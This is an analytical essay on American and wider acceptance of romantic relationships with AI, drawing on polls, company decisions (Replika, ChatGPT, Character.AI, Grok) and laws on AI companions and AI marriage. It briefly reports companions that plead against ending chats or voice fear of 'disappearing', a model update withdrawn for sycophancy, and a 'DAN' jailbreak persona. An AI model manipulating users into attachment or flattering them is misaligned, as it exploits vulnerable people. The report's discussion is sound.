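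Newport favours the explanation that acceptance of polygamy rose as part of a broader loosening of norms about sex and marriage. Over the same period, acceptance of divorce, sex outside marriage and births outside marriage grew by about as much. His explanation looks right, because polygamy had no Supreme Court victory and remained illegal in every state, yet its acceptance rose while these norms were loosening and fell once they tightened. Acceptance of AI romance could also rise or fall with these broader norms, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

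### Human cloning and affairs

American opinion of human cloning has barely changed. In 2001, 7% of Americans found it acceptable and 88% called it wrong. In 2026, the figures were 9% and 86%. In the polls on sex robots, opinion of a product that barely existed seemed to shift within three years, but the cloning polls show that opinion of a practice that doesn't exist can also stay nearly the same for 25 years. No one knows a cloned person, and cloning has no users to defend it.

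A technology can exist without becoming more accepted. Scientists can already clone animals, yet acceptance of animal cloning has fallen from 31% to 27%. IVF, which like human cloning is a laboratory route to a child, is a more hopeful comparison because it has given many families a baby. This suggests that visible benefits matter, but Gallup has no early readings on IVF, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly they change attitudes.

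Opinion on extramarital affairs is the most stable item, with 89% calling them wrong in both 2001 and 2026. Many people consider AI romance cheating. If they continue to, this norm will apply to married people's AI partners even if AI partners become acceptable for single people.

### The pullback of May 2026

Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025) described views of the 20 practices as largely stable. A year later, acceptance of births outside marriage, birth control, gambling, teenage sex and animal cloning had each dropped by six to nine points. Acceptance of birth control, gambling and animal cloning reached record lows. The table shows how these and related items have changed since 2022.

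| Morally acceptable | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 92% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 83% |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 70% | 70% | 68% | 67% | 58% |
| Sex between unmarried people | 76% | 72% | 69% | 68% | 65% |
| Gambling | 71% | 69% | 66% | 63% | 57% |
| Sex between teenagers | 46% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 35% |
| Pornography | 41% | 39% | 38% | 35% | 31% |
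| Polygamy | 23% | 23% | 23% | 21% | 19% |

Sampling error could explain some of the latest drops. In 2026 Gallup asked about 750 people each question, with a margin of error of five points. The margin for the whole 2025 sample was four points. The combined margin for two separate polls is the square root of 5² + 4², so a change of more than roughly 6.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The nine-point fall for births outside marriage exceeds that threshold. Sampling error is smaller for shares near 0% or 100%. For birth control, the margin for the change is around four points, well below the seven-point fall. The six-point falls for gambling and teenage sex are borderline.

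The five large falls in the same direction are not five independent pieces of evidence, because the same thousand or so people answered all the questions. If Gallup happened to reach an unusually traditional group, every item would drop together. A surplus of Republicans is not the explanation, because Gallup weighted both its 2025 and 2026 samples by party. But Gallup does not weight by religion, so the falls could come from having too many churchgoers in the sample.

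The falls for birth control and births outside marriage are just as large when measured from 2024, when the readings were as high as in 2025 or slightly higher. An unusual 2025 therefore wouldn't explain them, though that year may have been unusual. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the country's moral values were getting worse was 81% in 2024, 66% in 2025 and 80% in 2026.

The best reason to believe in a pullback is that it began before 2026. Acceptance of pornography, gambling and sex between unmarried people has fallen in four polls in a row, by 10 to 14 points in total. Newport's 2025 Gallup report, *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, said it was too early to tell whether the halt in rising acceptance would last. A year later, all six of the report's items on sex and marriage were lower, though several by only a point or two. Support for same-sex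 marriage has also declined since 2023.

Pew's data partly support this. Evans and Corichi show that the share calling contraceptives morally wrong rose from 4% in 2016 to 8% in 2025, before Gallup's sharp drop. The share calling abortion wrong hardly changed between 2017 and 2025 (48% and 47%). So Americans have very probably become less permissive about sex since 2022, but the size of the 2026 drop is uncertain, and some of it could easily reverse in next year's poll.

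Breaking the fall down by party explains little. Gallup found the most declines among independents, whose acceptance of births outside marriage fell by 13 points and of divorce by 14. Yet Republicans' acceptance of divorce rose by 12 points in the same year. Some of this is surely noise, because each group had only a few hundred people. Newport concedes that pollsters don't fully understand why people change their minds on these subjects.

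Births outside marriage give reason to doubt that familiarity will make people accept intimate relationships with AI. According to Gallup (2026), the share of American adults whose parents were unmarried when they were born rose from 8% in 2006 to 16% in 2026. Many more people now also have a friend born to unmarried parents, yet approval of such births fell.

### Which of these AI romance resembles

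Human cloning is the worst match for AI romance. AI romance already has users, and 54% of CIP's sample accept AI companions for lonely people, so it doesn't meet the blanket refusal that cloning does.

Polygamy is a closer analogy for people who regard the AI as a partner. In both cases, people want others to recognise an unfamiliar kind of relationship, and acceptance starts from a similar level. But polygamy involves several humans who can be jealous, exploited or left to care for the children, so critics of AI romance have to point to other harms.

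Pornography is the closest match overall. Like AI romance, it is a commercial product that people use alone, at home, without anyone's permission, and critics accuse it of replacing real intimacy. If the resemblance holds, AI romance will spread while most people go on disapproving of it. There is reason to expect this because users can easily stay silent and, unlike gay couples, need nothing from the state to carry on. Friends also can't get to know the partner, and young adults are not clearly more accepting than their elders.

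This forecast is weakest on how widely AI romance will spread. Only 2% to 3% of American adults have romantic chats with AI in any six-month period, about a tenth of the share who view pornography in a single month. Pornography is widely used despite disapproval, but that isn't evidence that demand for AI romance is nearly as large, and most people say they don't want an AI partner.

There are also reasons to doubt that the disapproval will last. People rarely ask their friends to respect their taste in pornography, but some people with AI partners wear rings and talk about love, so they have a motive to be open about the relationship. Some people drift into AI romance from using a chatbot for everyday tasks, a respectable beginning that is hard to imagine for pornography use. Some objections to pornography concern the people who appear in it, and these don't apply to a text chatbot. These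 differences could give AI romance a better chance of acceptance than pornography has had, especially when a relationship seems to be helping someone. But these arguments are speculative, while pornography has a fifteen-year record of wide use and almost no net gain in approval. Continued majority disapproval of AI romance is therefore more likely over the next decade, even if use grows several times over.

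## How companion companies respond to users and to public opinion

A pornography site can mostly ignore people who disapprove of it, because few of them would ever have been customers. An AI company is less free to ignore disapproval if it also wants to sell its romantic chatbot to offices and schools. Since 2023 several companies have added, removed or restored romantic features, usually under pressure. That pressure came mainly from paying users and from people worried about children, and rarely from public disapproval of adults having AI romances.

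### Replika

Until February 2023, Replika's paying subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions, which users called erotic roleplay. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The authority threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue if the company did not comply within 20 days. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay in every country, after which companions that used to reciprocate replied, "let's change the subject."

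The researchers compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before and after the change:

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.1%) | 321 (3.3%) |
| Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of posts that were negative rose from about 25% to 38%. The share did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor ordinary complaints about updates explain the increase. The evidence on mental health is weaker. Sixty-three posts is a small number, and when the researchers read 100 posts on serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described a struggle, although 32 of those blamed the change in Replika.

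On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, restore their old companion, including erotic roleplay. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in AI romances for *The AI Amplifier Effect* and credit the backlash with helping to bring the feature back. Luka probably also had a financial motive. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and setting its status to "partner" or "spouse" required a subscription, at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Users who had just bought a lifetime subscription had good reason to want a refund. The partial return placated these customers without offering sexual content to new users, including minors.

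### ChatGPT withdraws a model

ChatGPT is the most common platform in the Reddit forum for people with AI partners, even though it has no "spouse" setting. Many forum members had grown attached to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the resulting protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In 13% of the posts, users described relying on the model for practical purposes, for instance in a creative business.

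Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Just over half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" made such claims. People who missed the AI as a colleague and people who missed it as a lover could both demand a choice. This demand also gives supporters of AI romance something like the rights argument they otherwise lack, although a customer's claim to keep a product is much weaker than a couple's claim to equal treatment.

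*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave in within days and restored GPT-4o for paying users. The protest was loud but probably not large. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. Pang and colleagues write that "millions called for its return", but this is hard to believe. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found 61,846 original posts with the hashtag over eight months, and many people must have posted more than once. The protesters had more influence than a group of that size usually would, presumably because many of them were paying customers and newspapers covered their grief.

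The users who protested in August won GPT-4o back for only six months. In late September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 13 February 2026, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI had already listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements, so it regarded part of what these users valued most as a fault.

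Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, studied how such changes affect people with companions on general-purpose chatbots. They interviewed 13 of them, surveyed 43 and analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum. The forum's mood had been slowly improving before GPT-5 and slowly worsened afterwards. A third of its discussion concerned model changes and how to cope with them. Survey respondents ranked the AI company's influence on their relationship above that of their friends and family. For these people, a software update seems to be a bigger threat than social disapproval. But the sample is small and self-selected, and it would not include people whom disapproval had deterred from having an AI companion.

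Few of the relationships ended. People wrote instructions for how the new model should behave, kept documents recording the companion's history, or moved the companion to another company's chatbot. Some preferred GPT-5, including one who was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". When one company withdraws a romantic feature, some users therefore move to another company, often one with looser rules.

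### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, postponed it to early 2026, and in March 2026 put it on hold indefinitely.

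The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes four main problems:

- Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest, which engineers struggled to filter out.
- OpenAI's advisers feared unhealthy attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.
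- Its system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.
- Some investors saw no reason to risk the company's reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The Next Web suggests that the investors may have been decisive. If so, adult mode is the best available example of low acceptance keeping a romantic feature off the market, since the potential gains would look larger if the product were respectable. But full public acceptance would not have fixed the filters or the age estimates. OpenAI said it would first study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that the limits on erotic content remained.

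OpenAI has meanwhile become more restrictive with minors. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which uses no romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. According to Constantin (2026), the company places every user it detects as under 18 in this version.

### Character.AI

Two weeks after Altman's announcement, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters starting 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day, and later to less (Fortune (2025)). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to lawmakers and a series of lawsuits. A Florida family filed one of these lawsuits in October 2024 over the suicide of their 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in romantic conversation with one of the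 characters.

EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* points out that the ban could make it harder for advertisers to reach young people. A bioethicist at UC Berkeley warned that teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their companions (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*), a reasonable concern after what happened on the Replika forums. The company replied that it was phasing the change in slowly and directing users to mental health resources.

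In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but that explanation is too broad to show how much, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that companion apps in general cannot survive legal pressure.

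The company then tried to sell its users' conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million minors' accounts. It also reports that 42 state attorneys general asked the court to stop the sale before an auction on 1 December. The data include sexual exchanges, confessions of suicidal thoughts and users' IP addresses. People with no moral objection to AI romance may still decide after this that it is unwise.

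### xAI's romantic character

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok a character that the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called a "flirtatious girl with all the hallmarks of a manga character". No protest or public campaign seems to have prompted the addition. Olson, as quoted in The Week's *Are AI lovers replacing humans?*, thought the business could be lucrative for xAI, which was spending $1 billion a month, but complained that children could use the character with few obstacles. Grok also has a "Spicy mode", which TechSpot contrasts with OpenAI's caution.

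It is unclear how much revenue the character has brought in. Some people interviewed by Lee and colleagues praised Grok for its lack of restrictions after OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's, though they often disliked Grok's "frat-boy" manner. Grok later caused a scandal when people used it to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children. *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* mentions the scandal as background to OpenAI's retreat, so Grok's permissiveness may have made OpenAI more careful.

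xAI and OpenAI faced the same public at about the same time and made opposite decisions. The general level of acceptance cannot explain that difference. Their customers, investors and existing reputations probably can.

### The feedback loop

In principle, norms and products could reinforce each other like this:

1. Acceptance of AI romance rises, so romantic features do less damage to a company's reputation.
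2. Companies add such features, or stop removing them.
3. The features attract users and keep them for longer.
4. More people see AI romances or hear about them.
5. Some of them become more accepting, which starts the loop again, or they are repelled, and the backlash makes companies retreat.

The evidence that reputation affects which features companies offer comes mostly from OpenAI's investors, and it shows only that a serious threat to a company's reputation can stop a feature. No company is known to have added a feature because public acceptance of AI relationships had risen, and xAI added its companion character while acceptance was low.

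Replika's customers demanded refunds when their romantic features disappeared, which is good evidence that users value these features once they have them. It is less clear whether the features attract new users. Wu cites an estimate that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was a new flagship model with many other attractions. None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to find a partner. They had started with things like job applications, work advice and creative writing. AI romance can therefore spread through general-purpose chatbots even if no company decides to offer it.

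Relationships with AI sometimes become publicly visible. In early 2024, a woman known as Lisa posted about her relationship with "DAN", a version of ChatGPT that users create with a prompt meant to bypass its restrictions. Her posts on the Chinese platform rednote drew more than ten million views and, according to Pang and colleagues, helped form a community there. The protests over GPT-4o also made many private attachments public.

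But visibility also makes people more secretive. As public interest grew, Lee and colleagues' interviewees came to prefer private or invitation-only forums because they expected harassment on open ones. One told her adult children that she used AI for business. If the most contented users withdraw like this, outsiders will mostly hear about AI romance from lawsuits and people in distress.

The last step, from visibility to acceptance or backlash, is conjecture for now, because no published poll tracked acceptance across any of these episodes.

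The best-documented influence on these products is concern about children. A child comes to harm or sees sexual content, a regulator or a grieving family acts, and the company removes features, sometimes for adults as well. This can happen without any change in public opinion about adults' AI romances. It also fits the American polling, in which more voters wanted the law to keep under-16s away from romantic chatbots than objected to companies offering them at all. There is much better evidence for pressures that restrict romantic features than for pressures that expand them, so a forecast should not assume that products and acceptance will reinforce each other. But if companies learned to tell adults from children reliably, romantic features could spread with no rise in acceptance.

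### Design choices that depend on norms

**The default persona.** Many people drift into AI romance while using a chatbot for everyday tasks, so its default manner may matter more than any romantic setting. The commercial case for warmth is that users stay loyal to it. One protester told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Critics answer that warmth easily becomes flattery, and OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o for being too agreeable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. As long as AI romance embarrasses most people, a company that sells to employers has reason to keep its chatbot fairly reserved by default, while a companion app can be affectionate from the start.

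Companies can design a companion to start romance or to decline it. Several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said the companion made the first move, by confessing feelings or suddenly calling them "wife" or "boyfriend". It is hard to know who started it, because chatbots pick up the tone of a conversation. One interviewee thought the companion's flirting mirrored their own. A declaration of love from the companion may turn a casual user into a devoted one. The objection is that it draws in people who never asked for a relationship, some of whom are lonely or ill.

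Public opinion gives companies their own reason to limit flirting by chatbots. If users resemble other American adults, a chatbot that flirted with everyone would put off at least nine people for each one who might be interested. But when Replika companions suddenly began refusing users in 2023, users described it as sexual rejection, which they would not have felt if the companions had declined from the start.

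**Age checks.** Companies like to estimate age from behaviour because customers don't have to do anything. But if a service with 100 million adult users and 10 million minors misjudged 10% of each group, it would let a million minors into adult mode and shut ten million adults out. A stricter threshold would admit fewer minors but exclude more adults. Even where a company identifies teenagers correctly, its restrictions may fail. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers did not work as promised when the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested them.

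Checking identity documents would be more accurate, but it requires people to attach their legal names to something many of them hide from their families. The stigma around AI romance therefore makes users less willing to accept the most reliable kind of age check, and the attempted sale of Character.AI's chats must have made them more reluctant.

Frequent reminders that a companion is not human would spoil what companies such as Character.AI sell. Character.AI marketed its product as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The journalist Maia Szalavitz, quoted in The Week, argues that simulated humans leave people open to being "manipulated by the illusion of love", but a reminder can only help users who have forgotten that the companion is not human. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees, a practising family therapist, loved her companion while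 "knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". Banning a companion from implying that it has feelings, as in ChatGPT for Teens, would go further than a reminder because it would change how the companion behaves. Adults would probably resent such a ban more as AI romance became more accepted, but lawmakers who distrust these relationships may want to require it.

**Features that prolong use.** Pang and colleagues cite figures showing that people spent an average of more than an hour a day on Character.AI. In Lee and colleagues' study, some companions sent messages that seemed reluctant to end a conversation, and others sent messages expressing a fear of "disappearing", which often strengthened the user's attachment. The commercial reason to prolong use is strongest for a service that sells advertising, because every extra minute can earn money. With a flat subscription, a longer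 chat uses more computing power without bringing in more revenue that month, so the company mainly needs the customer to renew. A companion that makes customers feel guilty for leaving may also encourage them to renew.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features, and that OpenAI leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. Common Sense Media's results cast doubt on how completely OpenAI can switch them off. It can also be reasonable to let adults take risks that children may not, as with alcohol. Elgan's argument is stronger for features that few adults would knowingly choose, such as a companion that pleads with them to stay.

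Character.AI set a daily time limit for teenagers. Adults who see AI romance as similar to gambling may well find such a limit sensible, but those who see it as a relationship would reject it, just as they would reject a limit on talking to their spouse.

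## Laws on AI companions and on marriage to AI

Legislators have mostly not restricted adults' romantic relationships with AI. Their laws on AI companions protect children and people at risk of suicide, and usually pass with few votes against. A separate group of state laws and bills denies AI systems legal personhood, and a few of these would also rule out marriage to an AI. The marriage bans come closer to a judgment on the relationship itself, but they would change little for people with AI partners.

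| Measure | Status | What it means for an adult in an AI romance |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Referral to a crisis service if they mention suicide |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Little, since it protects minors |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion is not human, and crisis referrals |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Signed July 2026 | Notice that the companion is AI, and prompts to take breaks |
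| Federal GUARD Act | Passed committee in April 2026, with no sign of a full Senate vote since | An age check, and notice that the companion is not human |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published December 2025 | Reminders, and intervention if they seem dependent |
| Tennessee's personhood law | Enacted April 2026 | Nothing in practice |
| Ohio HB 469 | Heard in committee in 2025, with no recorded vote | Nothing in practice, since no state allows such marriages |

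### Rules for children and people in crisis

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, applies to any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, simple voice assistants and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. The definition doesn't depend on how a company markets its product, so it should cover general chatbots, and CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as an example. Much of AI romance happens on general chatbots, so a law limited to dedicated companion apps would have missed it.

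What a company must do depends on the user:

- For every user, it must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also disclose that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- For users it knows are minors, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours, it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

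Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

An adult who has talked to the same Replika companion for two years knows it is an AI, so California's SB 243 may never require the company to notify them of that. The law does not limit romantic or sexual conversation between adults and chatbots. Even for minors, it restricts explicit images and messages telling them to engage in sexual conduct, but not declarations of love.

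According to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), the law is meant to reduce "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how AI companions respond to talk of suicide. When Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 243, he did not sign AB 1064, a stricter bill that child advocates preferred.

Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, eleven months later. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it sets time limits for minors, requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and makes companies liable if they fail to prevent romantic roleplay with minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after what Senator Padilla's office calls "coaching by ChatGPT". OpenAI supported the law.

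The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) justifies the bill by the potential harm to children, not by any objection to adults' relationships with AI. It acknowledges that AI companions, including ones that simulate romance, can comfort people.

New York's law treats adults and minors alike. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours during a long one, that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer those users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Legislators passed the law with the state budget in spring 2025, about half a year after Sewell Setzer's family sued Character.AI. Hawaii has a similar law that requires companies to make disclosures and encourage users to take breaks, and bars companions from posing as mental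 health professionals, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Congress has considered going further. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, in response to what Medill (2026), Northwestern University's student news service, describes as a rise in cases of chatbots grooming children and driving them to suicide. According to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. Every chatbot would also have to verify its users' ages.

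The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The full Senate had not voted on it two months later, according to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that opposes the bill. ITIF argues that the bill restricts free speech and defines companions so broadly that minors would lose useful tutors and coaches. The age check would be the bill's only restriction on adults' access, but it may still deter people who keep an AI partner secret.

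In June, the House of Representatives passed a much weaker measure, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI but would not override state AI laws (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills of its own, and several senators had already called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another Senate bill, introduced in July, would prohibit romantic interactions between chatbots and children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026.

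China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user threatens suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship.

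The Chinese draft also covers adults' attachments, which the American laws on companions do not. Companies would have to watch for emotional dependence and intervene, and could not design a service to replace social interaction. These provisions come close to official disapproval of the relationship, because a contented adult who prefers an AI partner to human company might count as dependent. They can also be read as consumer protection, like a limit on gambling. The final rules could differ on any of these points.

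### Personhood and marriage

Section 1357.03 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from being a spouse or domestic partner, or holding any similar status, with a human or another AI. An attempt to marry one would be "void", but the bill sets no penalty for trying, so people could still hold a ceremony. The bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law and stops them from owning property or running companies.

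Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, told Fox News that the aim was to keep AI from gaining a spouse's legal powers, such as making financial and medical decisions for someone else. The bill also makes owners and users, rather than the AI, responsible for any harm. Someone could share these concerns about control and accountability without objecting to a neighbour having an AI girlfriend.

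Ohio's bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, but the Ohio House's page *House Bill 469* shows no vote. The bill will lapse unless legislators pass it before their two-year session ends this month.

Tennessee has enacted a narrower law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The House voted 93 to 2 for it, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. The law does not mention marriage, but it would rule out marriage to an AI if marriage requires two persons.

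Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, citing AI candidates for public office, AI chief executives, and people who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. One sponsor, Senator Mark Pody, wanted to set the boundary "while AI is still in its infancy" and distinguished AI from "God-created life". Ohio's sponsor gave mostly practical reasons, whereas Pody's reasons would apply however well AI partners treated people.

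Utah has also barred courts and government bodies from recognising AI, land, plants or bodies of water as legal persons, and a Missouri bill would deny AI both personhood and marriage rights, Fox News reports. According to LexBlog, the Oklahoma House voted 94 to 2 for a bill that would deny AI personhood. The range of things on Utah's list suggests that some legislators are concerned with legal personhood for non-humans in general, and little with AI romance.

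A different Tennessee bill could have affected adult relationships much more. As introduced, it could have made training an AI companion a felony, PPC Land reported. Such a rule would have made it hard to offer romantic chatbots to customers of any age. A version of the bill became law in May 2026, and it requires a report to the governor by the end of January 2027 (FastDemocracy).

### How opinion and law affect each other

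Legislators have been most active on keeping children away from romantic chatbots, the issue on which the public agrees most. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* shows that California's Senate passed the bill protecting minors by 39 to 0. Voting for such protections carries almost no electoral risk, whereas a legislator who proposed banning AI companions for adults would have to justify the state's interference in their private lives.

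Public opinion doesn't determine the details of these laws, though. Newsom declined to sign AB 1064 but signed SB 1119 eleven months later, and Californians' views on children and chatbots can hardly have changed in that time. In between, Raine's parents and other families campaigned for a stricter law, and OpenAI came to support one. In Congress, both chambers want to protect children but haven't agreed on how.

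Laws can also influence opinion, though the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling mainly changed people's beliefs about what others thought. A law on AI companions would probably have a weaker effect, because far fewer people would hear of it, but it could still matter in at least three ways.

One way the child-safety laws could affect acceptance of AI companions is by associating them with danger. SB 1119 is also known as "Adam's Law", a name that reminds people of a teenager who died. People who know little else about AI companions may come to think of them mainly as a cause of suicide, and extend that judgement to adults who use them. I think this is the laws' most likely effect on acceptance, even though nothing in them condemns adult users.

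The GUARD Act could have a more mixed effect. It would treat AI companions like alcohol, banning them for minors and allowing them for adults who prove their age. That would signal that they are risky, but also that adults may choose to use them. Most people accept adult drinking and disapprove of pornography, though the law keeps both from children, so an age limit alone is weak evidence of how accepted AI companions will become.

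Finally, a law can set a norm before most people have an opinion, as the personhood laws could. Tennessee now excludes AI from legal personhood, so anyone who wants an AI spouse recognised there must persuade a majority to repeal the law. Ohio's bill would do the same and would mention marriage explicitly. Such laws make legal change harder, but they don't necessarily stop opinion from changing. Public support for same-sex marriage kept rising even while voters were rejecting it in state referenda.

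Ohio's bill to ban marriage to chatbots might draw attention to an idea that few people had considered. Some people ridiculed the ban, according to an article on the Ohio House website. The ridicule could have reinforced the belief that nobody takes AI marriage seriously, or it could have made the ban look silly. No one seems to have polled people before and after to find out.

China's draft could do more to shape a norm among adults. It would require companies to intervene during the relationship, so users would repeatedly encounter official disapproval of depending on an AI. New York's reminders also appear during the relationship, but they only tell users that the companion isn't human, which most already know. If the Chinese rules did change behaviour, it would be hard to tell whether people had come to disapprove of AI romance or had just found it more annoying.

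### Weddings without legal effect

Some people hold weddings with AI partners without legal recognition. In late 2025, Yurina Noguchi held a wedding in western Japan with Klaus, an AI persona based on a video-game character and shown on her phone screen. The ceremony included vows and a virtual exchange of rings. Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026) reports that Noguchi's wedding planner holds at least one wedding to a virtual character each month.

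Japanese law does not recognise these marriages. They are also very rare, with a dozen ceremonies a year in a country with nearly half a million marriages, and some of the planner's "virtual characters" may not involve AI at all. But the weddings show that some people want others to witness their relationship, and in that respect these people behave more like couples seeking acceptance than like users of pornography.

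### The case against legal recognition

The legal scholar Inyoung Cheong makes the most developed argument against legal marriage to AI in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026). Cheong assumes a much better AI than any that exists. It has a lasting identity, perfect memory and real emotions, and it never means harm or gets its facts wrong. It is devoted to one person and independent of its manufacturer. If marriage to this AI would be a mistake, marriage to a present-day chatbot would be too.

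Cheong invents a lonely novelist called Brad to make the case for recognition as sympathetic as possible. Brad lives with an AI called Amer for decades and adopts his orphaned nephew, whom Amer helps bring up. When Brad's memory begins to fail, he wants Amer to make medical decisions for him, manage his legacy and keep caring for the child. He also wants the court to exclude his conversations with Amer, which prosecutors are trying to use in a custody dispute. A human spouse would have many of these powers and protections automatically.

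Cheong nevertheless opposes the marriage, mainly on four grounds:

- **Family ties.** Marriage joins two families, who share holidays, help in illness and care about the same children. Same-sex couples do this as well as any others. An AI brings no relatives, so society gets much less in return for the privileges it grants.
- **Freedom to leave.** A commitment means something because either partner could walk away. Amer cannot, which makes the relationship "a subscription maintained by payment".
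- **The company.** The manufacturer can change the companion's personality, and has a commercial interest in everything the user confides. The more attached users become, the harder it is for them to leave a company that treats them badly.
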